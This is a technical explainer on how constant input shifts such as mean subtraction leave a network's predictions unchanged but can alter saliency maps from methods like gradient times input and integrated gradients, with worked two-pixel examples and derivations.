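# How constant input shifts change gradient-based attributions without changing a network's predictions

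## Constant input shifts and why predictions do not change

A constant input shift adds one fixed vector to every input in a data set. Engineers routinely apply such shifts before they train a neural network, for instance when they subtract the average colour of the training images from every picture. The shift need not change any predictions, because the first layer of the network adds constants of its own, and a suitable change in those constants cancels the shift exactly. Saliency maps are heatmaps that researchers use to explain a prediction. Some methods produce different maps before and after the shift, even though the original and adjusted networks give the same output for every image. Researchers disagree about whether that is a fault in the methods.

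### Networks, class scores and saliency maps

An image classifier takes its input as a vector $x$, a list of numbers with one entry per pixel (three per pixel if the image is in colour). Each unit in the first layer multiplies every entry by a weight, sums the products, and adds one more constant, the bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

In these networks, $z$ then goes through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns $z$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the unit's activation. Each layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer returns a class score for each category the network can recognise. The category with the highest score is the prediction.

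The basic method for making a saliency map comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). The paper starts with a linear model, in which the score of class $c$ for an image $I$ is $w_c \cdot I + b_c$, and the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters for the class. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that approximation are the gradient, which gives the rate at which the class score changes as each pixel's value changes. The saliency map shows the absolute value of the gradient at each pixel, or the largest absolute value among the three channels if the image is in colour.

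More generally, a saliency map is any set of scores, one per input feature, meant to show what mattered to a prediction. Many later methods aim at attributions, which are scores that measure each feature's contribution to the output, not just the output's sensitivity to that feature. The bias complicates this aim because it adds to the class score but belongs to no pixel, so a map has no obvious place for it.

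### Where constant shifts come from

The simplest constant shift is a change of encoding. A greyscale image may store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0, and subtracting 1 from every pixel converts the first format into the second. Similarly, subtracting 273.15 converts a temperature from Kelvin to Celsius.

Mean subtraction is the constant shift that practitioners meet most often. The lecture notes *Data Preprocessing* call it the most common form of preprocessing and describe it as moving the cloud of data points so that its centre lies at the origin. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), which introduced the widely used VGG networks, lists only one preprocessing step, subtracting the mean red, green and blue values from each pixel. Other work subtracts a mean image, which has a separate value at every position. *Spatial Pyramid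 Pooling in Deep Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition* (2014) subtracts a mean image, warped to the required size, from images in the large photograph collection ImageNet, and the single number 128 from images in two smaller data sets.

A constant shift adds the same vector $m$ to every input. The shift is uniform if all entries of $m$ are equal, as when 128 is subtracted from every pixel, and patterned if they differ, as when a mean image is subtracted. Subtracting a mean colour is patterned because red, green and blue get different values, although within each channel the same value is subtracted at every pixel.

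Standardisation subtracts each feature's mean, which is a shift, and then divides by the feature's standard deviation, which changes the scale. A network can compensate for the division too, but only by multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its feature, which changes the gradient. A shift alone requires no change to the weights, so it is the cleaner test case.

Image preprocessing has no single standard convention. The Keras function *imagenet_preprocess_input*, as described in R Documentation, has three modes. One centres each colour channel without scaling, another maps pixels to the range from −1 to 1, and the third maps them to the range from 0 to 1 and then normalises each channel. So 0 can represent mid-grey or the average colour of ImageNet, depending on the mode.

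### How a bias cancels the shift

Suppose a network $f_1$ works on the original inputs, and every input $x$ now becomes $x + m$. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, build a partner network $f_2$ for the shifted inputs. They copy $f_1$ and change only the first-layer biases. For a unit with weights $w$ and bias $b_1$, the new bias is

$$b_2 = b_1 - w \cdot m.$$

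On the shifted input that unit now computes

$$w \cdot (x + m) + b_2 = w \cdot x + w \cdot m + b_1 - w \cdot m = w \cdot x + b_1,$$

which is what it computed before. This holds for every unit in the first layer, so every first-layer activation is the same. Later layers receive nothing except those activations, and their weights and biases have not changed either, so all the activations after them and all the class scores agree as well. Hence $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$. The network $f_2$ is the compensated network.

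More generally, $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$, so $f_2$ undoes the shift and then runs the old network. One can build $f_2$ by placing a subtraction step in front of $f_1$, and the bias formula then follows from a standard rule for merging layers. *From Deep to Shallow* (Shulzhenko, Spadaro and Tartaglione, 2026) states that two consecutive fully connected layers with no ReLU between them equal a single layer with weights $W_2 W_1$ and bias $W_2 b_1 + b_2$, where the subscripts number the layers. The subtraction step is a layer whose weight matrix is the identity and whose bias is $-m$. Merging it with the old first layer, which has weights $W$ and bias $b$, leaves the weights at $W$ and changes the bias to $b - Wm$, which is the same compensation as before, written for all the units at once.

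A network with two pixels and one unit is enough to see the effect:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2 + 1),$$

where $x_1$ is the left pixel, $x_2$ the right pixel, 0 is black and 1 is white. For an image with a black left pixel and a white right pixel, the input is (0, 1) and the output is 2. Now re-encode the pixels so that black is −1 and white is 0. The shift is $m = (-1, -1)$, and $w \cdot m = (-2)(-1) + (1)(-1) = 1$, so the new bias is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the compensated network is

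$$f_2(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(-2x_1 + x_2).$$

The same image is now (−1, 0), and the output is again 2. With only two pixels and two colours there are four possible images, so one can check them all:

| Image (left, right) | $f_1$, original encoding | $f_2$, shifted encoding | $f_1$ fed the shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| black, white | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| black, black | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| white, white | 0 | 0 | 1 |
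| white, black | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows a different experiment that is easy to confuse with compensation. The inputs shift but the network stays the same, so the output for the black-and-white image rises from 2 to 3. (The output in the bottom row is unchanged only because the ReLU returns zero in both cases.) *Offset equivariant networks and their applications* (Cotogni and Cusano, 2022) treats a uniform offset to a greyscale picture as a change in brightness, and shows that each unit of a linear layer changes by the offset times the sum of the unit's weights. Ordinary networks do not automatically cancel that term. Cotogni and Cusano design special layers to control it so that networks behave consistently when the lighting changes.

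The error is common in practice, though often mild. Albumentations' *Input Normalization* (2025), a guide from the makers of an image-processing library, advises users of pretrained models to keep the normalisation constants from the original training, because the model learned from inputs normalised that way. *DenseNet* (2014) measured the effect of one such mismatch. It replaced the mean image in the preprocessing of a pretrained AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, with a single mean colour, without adjusting the network. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.2 per cent. An exact compensation would have kept the accuracy and the class scores for every image the same. If a saliency map changes after an uncompensated shift, that is unsurprising, because the network's computation has changed as well.

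Kindermans and colleagues construct the compensated network $f_2$ instead of training it from scratch on the shifted data. A network trained that way would generally differ from the original in more than its biases, because training starts from random weights and follows a path that depends on the inputs.

### When a bias can absorb the shift

In a fully connected layer, each unit has its own bias and a separate weight for every pixel. Any constant shift $m$, uniform or patterned, therefore adds a single number, $w \cdot m$, to each unit's pre-activation, and subtracting that number from the unit's bias cancels the shift.

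Most image networks begin with a convolutional layer instead. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes one value at each position. Each output channel has one kernel and one bias, which the layer adds at every position (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2021, *Diverse Branch Block*). So the bias can cancel a shift only if the shift changes the channel's output by the same amount at every position.

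Away from the borders, a convolution's bias can absorb a uniform shift. If every pixel rises by $p$, the output rises by $p$ times the sum of the kernel's weights at every position. Ding and colleagues use this fact to fold a constant into the bias when they merge two convolutions. The same holds for colour images with a separate constant for each channel, because each constant is multiplied by the sum of that channel's kernel weights, and the total is the same at every position. The bias can therefore offset the subtraction of a mean colour in the interior of the image, even though the entries of $m$ differ.

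Borders are the exception. A kernel centred on an edge pixel reaches beyond the image, and networks commonly use zero padding, which, as *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2020) defines it, treats all values outside the image as zero. The shift moves the pixels and leaves the padding where it was. Take a kernel of three by three weights, all equal to 1, and shift the image by −1:

- In the interior, the kernel covers nine image pixels and the output drops by 9.
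- Along an edge it covers six image pixels, and the output drops by 6.
- In a corner it covers four, and the output drops by 4.

Raising the bias by 9 corrects the interior but leaves the edges too high by 3 and the corners too high by 5. This happens because zero now means white instead of black, so the zero padding puts a white frame around the picture.

The error also spreads beyond the outermost pixels. The textbook chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* notes that a value computed by two successive five-by-five convolutions depends on four pixels in each direction. A disturbance at the border therefore reaches further inward with every layer and can change the class scores.

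The padding problem has several exact remedies. The most direct is to pad the shifted image with $m$ instead of zero, so that the padding shifts by the same amount as the image. Ding and colleagues do the equivalent when they merge convolutions, by also putting the constant they want to fold away into the padding. Padding that copies values from the image, as Cotogni and Cusano require for their networks, needs no correction because a uniform shift changes it along with the image.

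Even with correct padding, a layer's single bias generally cannot compensate for a shift $m$ that varies from place to place, because the kernel's response to $m$ depends on the kernel's position. Suppose $m$ is a checkerboard of zeros and ones, and the kernel is again three by three with all weights equal to 1. The kernel covers five ones when centred on a one and four when centred on a zero, so the layer would need two alternating biases. Some kernels do respond equally everywhere, such as one whose weights are all zero, but there is no reason to expect a trained layer to consist of them. The same problem arises when $m$ is a mean image.

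Explicitly subtracting the shift, $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$, works for any architecture because it undoes the shift before the first layer and before any padding. Merging the subtraction into the convolution afterwards is optional, and may be impossible if the convolution pads its input. Shulzhenko and colleagues report that no known closed-form merger holds for all inputs in that case. The difference between subtracting and merging is somewhat relevant to the experiments of Kindermans and colleagues, who apply patterned as well as uniform shifts. Their main test network is fully connected, so its biases can compensate for both.

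A smaller complication is that some convolutional layers have no bias. These layers are often followed by batch normalisation, which subtracts a stored mean from each channel, rescales the result and adds a constant. In a trained network, the correction can go into the stored mean instead.

### Input invariance

With the compensated network in hand, one can ask of any saliency method whether it gives the same map for $f_1$ at $x$ as for $f_2$ at $x + m$. Kindermans and colleagues named the corresponding requirement input invariance in 2017. In their definition, a saliency method must mirror the sensitivity of the model with respect to transformations of the input. If a transformation makes no difference to the model, it should make none to the map. Writing $A(f, x)$ for the map that a method produces for network $f$ at input $x$, the requirement for a constant shift is

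$$A(f_2, x + m) = A(f_1, x) \quad \text{whenever} \quad f_2(x + m) = f_1(x) \text{ for all } x.$$

In the two-pixel case, each pixel should therefore get the same score whether one explains the output 2 of $f_1$ at (0, 1) or the output 2 of $f_2$ at (−1, 0).

Kindermans and colleagues present input invariance as a second axiom beside an older one, implementation invariance, which requires identical attributions for two networks that give equal outputs for all inputs. The older axiom does not cover constant shifts because $f_1$ and $f_2$ are different functions. Given the vector (−1, 0), $f_1$ returns 3 and $f_2$ returns 2. Their outputs agree only when each original input is paired with its shifted version. Input invariance requires attribution methods to respect this pairing, but whether they should is a separate question. The definition also covers transformations in general, while Kindermans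 and colleagues examined only constant shifts.

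## What the algebra shows for gradients and gradient times input

By the chain rule, a constant input shift does not change a plain gradient saliency map. Gradient times input multiplies each feature's gradient by the feature's value, so each feature's attribution changes by the shift times the gradient.

### The gradient map

The compensated network is $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$. Since $m$ is constant, $x - m$ changes at the same rate as $x$, and the chain rule gives $\nabla f_2(x) = \nabla f_1(x - m)$. At the shifted input $x + m$ this becomes

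$$\nabla f_2(x + m) = \nabla f_1(x).$$

The map of Simonyan and colleagues depends only on the gradient, so it stays the same too.

Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the gradient, gives the same gradient for both networks. It starts at the class score and works back to the input, multiplying a signal by each layer's weights and stopping it at each ReLU that was inactive. The two networks share all their weights, and every ReLU receives the same number in both. Only the first-layer biases differ, and backpropagation does not use them.

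The gradient does not exist where a ReLU's input is exactly zero, which happens for the all-white image in the two-pixel network. Software assigns a slope there by convention, usually zero, and does the same for both networks. For the image with a black left pixel and a white right pixel, the unit is active in both networks, so the gradient exists and is (−2, 1) in each.

### Gradient times input

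To turn a sensitivity into a contribution, many methods multiply the gradient by the input, because in a linear model the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ adds to the output. Writing $\odot$ for multiplication feature by feature, the map for the original network is $x \odot \nabla f_1(x)$. For the compensated network it is

$$(x + m) \odot \nabla f_2(x + m) = (x + m) \odot \nabla f_1(x) = x \odot \nabla f_1(x) + m \odot \nabla f_1(x).$$

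The last term is the whole change. It is zero only at features where the shift or the gradient is zero.

In the two-pixel network, multiplying the original input (0, 1) by the gradient (−2, 1) gives scores of (0, 1). The shifted input (−1, 0) gives scores of (2, 0). The difference, (2, −1), is the shift (−1, −1) times the gradient. The shift therefore moves all the credit from the right pixel to the left, even though the picture and the output of 2 stay the same. The all-black picture has the same gradient, so its scores change by the same amount, from (0, 0) to (2, −1), while its output stays at 1.

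This derivation gives the exact change for any network and any input where the gradient exists, so no experiment is needed to show that the change happens. It does not show that the second map is worse than the first. The two-pixel network's score rises when the left pixel gets darker or the right pixel gets brighter, and each map reflects one of these two effects.

For a uniform shift, the two maps differ by the gradient map times a constant. In MNIST, whose images are handwritten digits in white on black, this changes which pixels can get nonzero scores. If black is 0 and white is 1, the background gets a score of zero however strongly the network responds to it, and only the strokes can get nonzero scores. If black is −1 and white is 0, fully white strokes get zero and the background can get nonzero scores. Kindermans and colleagues object that multiplying by the input restricts attribution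 to non-zero inputs without justification.

In a related experiment in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) multiplied the input by random numbers instead of the gradient. They found that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when most of the input is zero, as in MNIST. Much of what a viewer recognises in a gradient-times-input map is therefore the input image itself, and re-encoding that image changes which pixels are zero.

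Someone who is free to choose the shift can also choose the map, at least for one image. Suppose the desired scores for the image $x$ are $\hat{s}$. Kindermans and colleagues solve for the shift:

$$m_i = \frac{\hat{s}_i}{\partial f_1(x) / \partial x_i} - x_i.$$

For instance, giving both pixels of the black-and-white image a score of 5 requires a shift of (−2.5, 4). The shifted input is (−2.5, 5), the compensating bias is −8, and the output is still 2. The formula fails where the gradient is zero, because no shift can change the score there, and it gives very large shifts where the gradient is small. Other images get the same shift but have different gradients, so their maps change differently.

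### How much the scores change

Dividing the new score by the old one removes the gradient and leaves

$$\frac{x_i + m_i}{x_i} = 1 + \frac{m_i}{x_i}.$$

A shift therefore matters more when it is large relative to the feature's value. Suppose a linear model includes the term $wT$ for temperature. At 20 °C, the term's score is $20w$ with data in Celsius and $293.15w$ with data in Kelvin, about 14.7 times as much. Both models use the same weight, and the constant term offsets the difference in scores so that the predictions match.

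A change of that size can easily reorder the features. If $w$ is 0.1 and another feature scores 5, temperature scores 29.3 in Kelvin and ranks first, but scores 2 in Celsius and ranks second. The sign can also change. At −10 °C, the score is $-10w$ in Celsius and $263.15w$ in Kelvin. The same can happen with images, because preprocessing typically moves zero into the middle of the range of values. Subtracting 128 from pixels between 0 and 255 makes every pixel below 128 negative, which reverses the sign of its score unless the score was zero.

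### Where the credit comes from

In the two-pixel network the scores add up to 1 in the original encoding and to 2 in the shifted one, although the output is 2 both times. The missing credit belongs to the bias. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, show that the output of any ReLU network splits exactly into an input part and a bias part:

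$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k},$$

where $k$ runs over all the biases in the network.

The proof starts with networks that have no biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number $k$ multiplies the output by $k$, because weights and ReLUs both preserve positive scaling. If the input grows by a small fraction $\epsilon$, the output grows by $\epsilon f(x)$. This growth also equals $\epsilon \, x \cdot \nabla f(x)$ by the definition of the gradient, so $f(x) = x \cdot \nabla f(x)$. To include biases, Srinivas and Fleuret treat each one as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and apply the same result to the enlarged input.

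For the black-and-white image, the original network's output has an input part of 1 and a bias part of 1. The compensated network has no bias left, so its input part is 2 and its bias part is 0. In general, each first-layer bias falls by $w \cdot m$, and these reductions, each weighted by the output's sensitivity to that bias, sum to $m \cdot \nabla f_1(x)$. The pixels' total rises by exactly that amount. If the amount is negative, credit moves from the pixels to the biases. The biases in later layers keep their values and their share of the output.

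Completeness, the property that scores add up to the output, can therefore depend on the encoding. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists gradient times input as complete only for linear models. Srinivas and Fleuret's result adds ReLU networks without biases, which are not linear. But shifting the inputs of a bias-free network and compensating for the shift introduces first-layer biases of $-w \cdot m$, and the scores generally stop adding up to the output. In the two-pixel example, the shift instead removes the only bias and makes the scores complete.

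*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently smooth models, any attribution method that satisfies the common axioms of completeness, sensitivity and linearity equals gradient times input plus a remainder. The remainder disappears if the model is linear. Otherwise, such a method can stay the same under a shift, because the remainder may cancel the change in gradient times input. This can happen with methods such as integrated gradients, which measure contributions from a baseline, if the baseline moves with the data.

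### Putting the biases into the map

Srinivas and Fleuret's saliency method, FullGrad, includes both pixels and biases in its map, so the map might be expected to stay the same if credit only moves between them. In a convolutional layer the bias terms have positions, so one can draw them as an image for each channel. FullGrad adds these images to the gradient-times-input map, but first it takes the absolute value of each image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1 and enlarges it to the size of the input.

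A small convolutional example shows what this does under a shift. Take two pixels and a kernel with a single weight of 1 and a bias of 1, followed by a ReLU at each position, and let the class score be the sum of the two activations:

$$f_1(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 + 1).$$

The input (0, 1) gives an output of 3. A shift of −1 changes the input to (−1, 0) and the bias to 2, and the output remains 3.

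| | Original encoding | Shifted encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Bias terms | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Sum with signs | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Sum of absolute values | (1, 2) | (3, 2) |

If the map keeps the signs, the moved credit cancels and the map stays the same. If it uses absolute values, the right pixel is brighter before the shift and the left pixel is brighter after it. Rescaling does not remove this difference, because the bias terms are equal at both positions and the gradient-times-input map becomes (0, 1) before the shift and (1, 0) after it.

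With a one-weight kernel, the signed sum cancels exactly at each pixel. A wider kernel spreads each pixel's credit over several positions in the first layer, so only the total is sure to cancel. Srinivas and Fleuret tried a signed version without rescaling. It did better on the task of turning the digit 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels but worse on their two main benchmarks, so they kept the absolute values for general use.

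They also point out that the stored averages in batch normalisation act as implicit biases, which were often much larger than the explicit ones in the practical networks they looked at. A decomposition that leaves out these implicit biases will not add up to the output, and it may miss the place where a network has absorbed the shift.

### Methods that modify the gradient

The layer-by-layer argument for the gradient covers a whole family of methods. A compensated shift changes the input values and the first-layer biases and nothing else. Any method that computes its map from the weights and the activations of the hidden layers must therefore give the same result for both networks. Several well-known methods differ from the gradient only in when they let the backward signal through a ReLU:

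| Method | The signal passes a ReLU if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | the unit was active |
| DeconvNet | the signal is positive |
| Guided backpropagation | the unit was active and the signal is positive |
| Rectified Gradients | the unit's activation times the signal exceeds a threshold |

Each of the four conditions gives the same result in both networks, so the same signal reaches the input. DeconvNet and guided backpropagation use that signal as the map, so their maps do not change.

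A method can satisfy input invariance and still produce maps that depend very little on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and compared the maps before and after. The gradient map changed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, which satisfies input invariance, did not change however much of the network they randomised.

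In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) designed Rectified Gradients to remove visual noise. The method sets the threshold in each layer at a chosen percentile of the products of activation and signal. When the signal $R$ reaches the input, the method multiplies it by the input and sets negative results to zero, which gives a final score of $\max(0, x_i R_i)$. After a shift, the score is $\max(0, (x_i + m_i) R_i)$. For the two-pixel network, with a threshold low enough to let the signal through, the map changes from (0, 1) to (2, 0), as it does with gradient times input.

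Kim, Seo and colleagues prove that with a threshold of zero, their method equals guided backpropagation times the input, with negative results set to zero. Guided backpropagation alone does not change under the shift, so the multiplication by the input is the only reason their method's attributions change.

PatternNet replaces the weights in the backward pass with learned patterns, which are the directions in which a unit's inputs vary with its output. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, arguing that a weight does not show where the relevant signal is, because a network also uses weights to cancel irrelevant variation. In their toy example, the signal appears only in the first of two features, and a disturbance appears equally in both. The best weights are (1, −1), and the second feature has a large weight only because subtracting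 it removes the disturbance.

As long as the patterns stay fixed, PatternNet's map is unchanged for the same reason as the gradient's. Re-estimating the patterns on shifted data is a different matter, and the result depends on the estimator. The simpler estimator uses the covariance between the input $x$ and the unit's output $y$ before the ReLU, and adding a constant to $x$ does not change a covariance. The estimator that Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues prefer for ReLU units treats active and inactive cases separately. For active cases the pattern is proportional to

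$$\mathbb{E}_+[xy] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_+$ is the average over inputs that activate the unit and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all inputs. Replacing $x$ with $x + m$ adds $m(\mathbb{E}_+[y] - \mathbb{E}[y])$, which is not zero if the unit is sometimes inactive.

The effect can be large. If the four images of the two-pixel network are equally common, the covariance estimator gives the pattern (−0.4, 0.2) in both encodings. The estimator for active cases gives (0, 1) in the original encoding and about (−0.57, −0.14) in the shifted one. Replacing $\mathbb{E}[y]$ with $\mathbb{E}_+[y]$ would turn the expression into a covariance over the active cases and remove the problem. Kindermans and colleagues report that PatternNet satisfies input invariance. They base this on the two networks having identical weights and patterns, and the result is correct under that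 condition.

### Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad

Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations, which makes it look like a candidate for the same trouble as gradient times input. But its activations come from late in the network. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, one for each channel $k$, and average the gradient of the class score over all positions in each map to get a weight $\alpha_k$. The saliency map is

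$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big).$$

Feature maps and gradients at that layer are the same in both networks, so the Grad-CAM map is too. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for a standard VGG network. To get finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues enlarge it and multiply it by the map from guided backpropagation. The shift changes neither map, so their product also stays the same.

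Like all the proofs here, this one assumes exact compensation. If zero padding changes the activations near the border, the change can reach the last convolutional layer and alter the Grad-CAM map.

SmoothGrad is a wrapper for other methods. It adds random noise to the input many times, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. If the underlying method gives the same map for both networks at every input, it does so for every noisy copy, and the averages agree. If the underlying method is gradient times input, the noisy copies $x + g_1, \dots, x + g_N$ give an average that changes by

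$$m \odot \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \nabla f_1(x + g_n),$$

which is the shift times the SmoothGrad version of the gradient. Averaging therefore smooths the change but does not remove it. The comparison has to use the same noise for both networks, because with separate draws even two runs on the same network give slightly different maps.

### Shifting and rescaling have opposite effects

The division step in standardisation reverses the roles of the two basic methods. If each feature $x_i$ becomes $x_i / s_i$, the compensating change in the weights makes the gradient $s_i$ times as large. In gradient times input the two factors cancel:

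$$\frac{x_i}{s_i} \cdot s_i \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i} = x_i \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_i}.$$

A gradient is a rate, so many units of output per unit of input, and it depends on the unit but not on where the scale starts. Multiplying by the input removes the unit and brings in the starting point. The temperature term from above, in a model that always gives the same output, shows both effects:

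| Scale | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees Celsius | 20 | $w$ | $20w$ |
| Tenths of a degree Celsius | 200 | $0.1w$ | $20w$ |
| Kelvin | 293.15 | $w$ | $293.15w$ |
| Degrees Fahrenheit | 68 | $0.56w$ | $37.8w$ |

Fahrenheit and Celsius differ in both scale and zero point, so converting between them changes both the gradient and gradient times input. Standardising data also changes both. With mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the gradient becomes $\sigma \odot \nabla f_1(x)$ and gradient times input becomes $(x - \mu) \odot \nabla f_1(x)$.

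So ordinary preprocessing can change the attributions from both methods, though the practical effect varies. Dividing every pixel by 255 multiplies the whole gradient map by 255, which makes no difference once the map is normalised for display. Dividing features by different standard deviations changes their relative gradient scores and can change their ranking. If each channel of a colour image has its own standard deviation, the division can also change which channel has the largest gradient at a pixel, and so change the map of Simonyan and colleagues.

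### The same algebra inside the network

The same derivation applies to hidden layers. Let $h$ be the values at a hidden layer whose next layer multiplies them by weights $W$ and adds a bias. Adding a constant $c$ to $h$ and subtracting $Wc$ from that bias leaves every later value unchanged. But a score that multiplies the hidden values by their gradients changes by $c \odot \partial f / \partial h$.

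Such a shift is easy to add in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Each attention head computes a weighted average of vectors with weights that sum to one, so adding $c$ to all the vectors adds $c$ to the average, and the bias of the next layer can subtract its effect. Grad-CAM has the same weakness at the layer it uses. Adding a constant $c_k$ to each feature map, and compensating for it afterwards, adds $\sum_k \alpha_k c_k$ at every position before the final ReLU, so the highlighted area can grow or shrink.

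*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) examines how rescaling inside a network changes the gradients taken with respect to its parameters. Engineers use the size of these gradients to decide, for example, which attention heads to remove to make a model smaller. A head computes its attention weights from products of two sets of vectors, queries and keys. Kim multiplies the parameters that produce a head's queries by a number $c$ and divides those that produce its keys by $c$. The products and the model's outputs stay the same, but the gradient for the query parameters is divided by $c$ and the gradient for the key parameters is multiplied by $c$. Choosing a separate $c$ for each head can produce any ranking of the heads by gradient size.

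In 66 tests on layers of language classifiers, Kim compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after such a rescaling. In the median test, only one of the three stayed the same. Ranking heads by how much removing each one changes the output gave the same top three every time. In the most extreme of 14 pruning tests, two versions of a sentiment classifier made identical predictions before pruning, but afterwards one had 94.84 per cent accuracy and the other had 50.92 per cent. Kim chose the scaling factors, so these results show how large the effect can be, not its usual size. Milder factors still changed which heads were removed, with accuracy gaps of about 18 percentage points on two data sets and less than one point on a third.

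Kim describes the constant-shift test as an input-side analogue of this audit, but Kim's two versions of a model are the same function, so their input gradients are also equal. The original and compensated networks in the constant-shift test are different functions. Rescaling changes raw parameter gradients but cancels out in the product of a parameter or activation with its gradient, just as rescaling an input cancels out in gradient times input. A constant shift, by contrast, changes the products but not the gradients.

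Kim's main remedy is to make the paired parameters equal in size before measuring their gradients. Both versions of a model then had the same heads pruned in all 14 tests, although removing those heads could still reduce accuracy.

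## What the algebra shows for methods that use a baseline

Many attribution methods score a feature by comparing the input with a baseline, a second input that represents the absence of information. A constant shift leaves their maps unchanged if the baseline shifts with the data, but generally changes them if the baseline stays fixed, because the same baseline values then represent a different image. Some formulas have an implicit baseline, usually the all-zero input, which the user cannot shift without rewriting the formula. For example, in a linear model, gradient times input gives feature $i$ the score $w_i x_i$, which is the change in output when the feature moves from zero to $x_i$.

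### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, designed integrated gradients to catch contributions that the gradient at the input misses. Their example is the function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat from there on. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the output is higher than it was at $x = 0$. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline $x_0$ to the input $x$, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

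$$\mathrm{IG}_i(f, x, x_0) = (x_i - x_{0,i}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x_0 + \alpha (x - x_0)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example, the average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so $x$ gets a score of 1. The method is complete, meaning that the scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x_0)$.

Now shift the data by $m$, compensate the network, and move the baseline to $x_0 + m$. The distance is the same as before, because $(x + m) - (x_0 + m) = x - x_0$. Every point on the new line is a point on the old line plus $m$, and the gradient of $f_2$ at the shifted point equals the gradient of $f_1$ at the original one. The two integrals therefore agree, and

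$$\mathrm{IG}(f_2, x + m, x_0 + m) = \mathrm{IG}(f_1, x, x_0).$$

Software approximates the integral with an average over points on the line, typically 20 to 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. The equality still holds because the points match one by one.

If the baseline stays at zero, the same identity, with $-m$ as the original baseline, gives

$$\mathrm{IG}(f_2, x + m, 0) = \mathrm{IG}(f_1, x, -m).$$

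Keeping the zero baseline after a shift thus has exactly the same effect as leaving the data alone and changing the baseline from 0 to $-m$. In the two-pixel network $m$ is (−1, −1), so $-m$ is (1, 1), the all-white image:

| Network and input | Baseline | Baseline image | Output at baseline | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ at (0, 1) | (0, 0) | black | 1 | (0, 1) |
| $f_2$ at (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | white | 0 | (2, 0) |
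| $f_2$ at (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | black | 1 | (0, 1) |

A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. The picture is black on the left and white on the right, so the left side scores zero with an all-black baseline and the right side scores zero with an all-white one. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) mention in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that, with a black baseline, the black pixels of a blackbird get no credit even if the network uses them to recognise the bird.

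When the baseline stays at zero, completeness determines how much the sum of the scores changes. The scores used to add up to $f_1(x) - f_1(0)$ and now add up to $f_1(x) - f_1(-m)$, so the total changes by $f_1(0) - f_1(-m)$, which is 1 here. There is no equally simple formula for a single feature's score. In a linear model, each score changes by $m_i w_i$, as with gradient times input, but in a nonlinear network the line from the baseline to the input also passes through different points, where the gradients are different.

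### Which baselines move with the data

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition, and describe it as an image with all pixel intensities at zero. A black image is all zeros only if the encoding stores black as 0. After mean subtraction, an all-zero input is the average image. In climate science, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the right XAI method*, standardise temperature maps separately at every grid point. They give all zeros as a typical baseline for standardised data, which here represents the average training temperature at each grid point. On unstandardised data, the same zeros would mean zero degrees everywhere, on whichever temperature scale the data uses.

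A baseline computed from the preprocessed data usually moves without anyone having to think about it, though the type of shift can matter:

| Baseline | After a uniform shift | After a patterned shift |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | stays | stays |
| Lowest value in the data set, used at every pixel | moves with the data | generally does not match |
| Lowest value at each pixel separately | moves with the data | moves with the data |
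| Mean of the training images, or the images themselves | moves with the data | moves with the data |
| Blurred copy of the input | moves with the data, except perhaps at the borders | generally does not match |

Kindermans and colleagues use the lowest value in the data set as their black baseline, so it works for their uniform shift but fails when they add a checkerboard. Two pixels that each take the values 0 and 1 are enough to reproduce the failure. If the shift adds 1 to the right pixel only, that pixel takes the values 1 and 2. The lowest value in the data set is still 0, so the baseline remains (0, 0), while the black image is now (0, 1). The scores change from (0, 1) to (0, 2). Taking the minimum at each pixel would have given (0, 1) as the baseline and left the scores unchanged.

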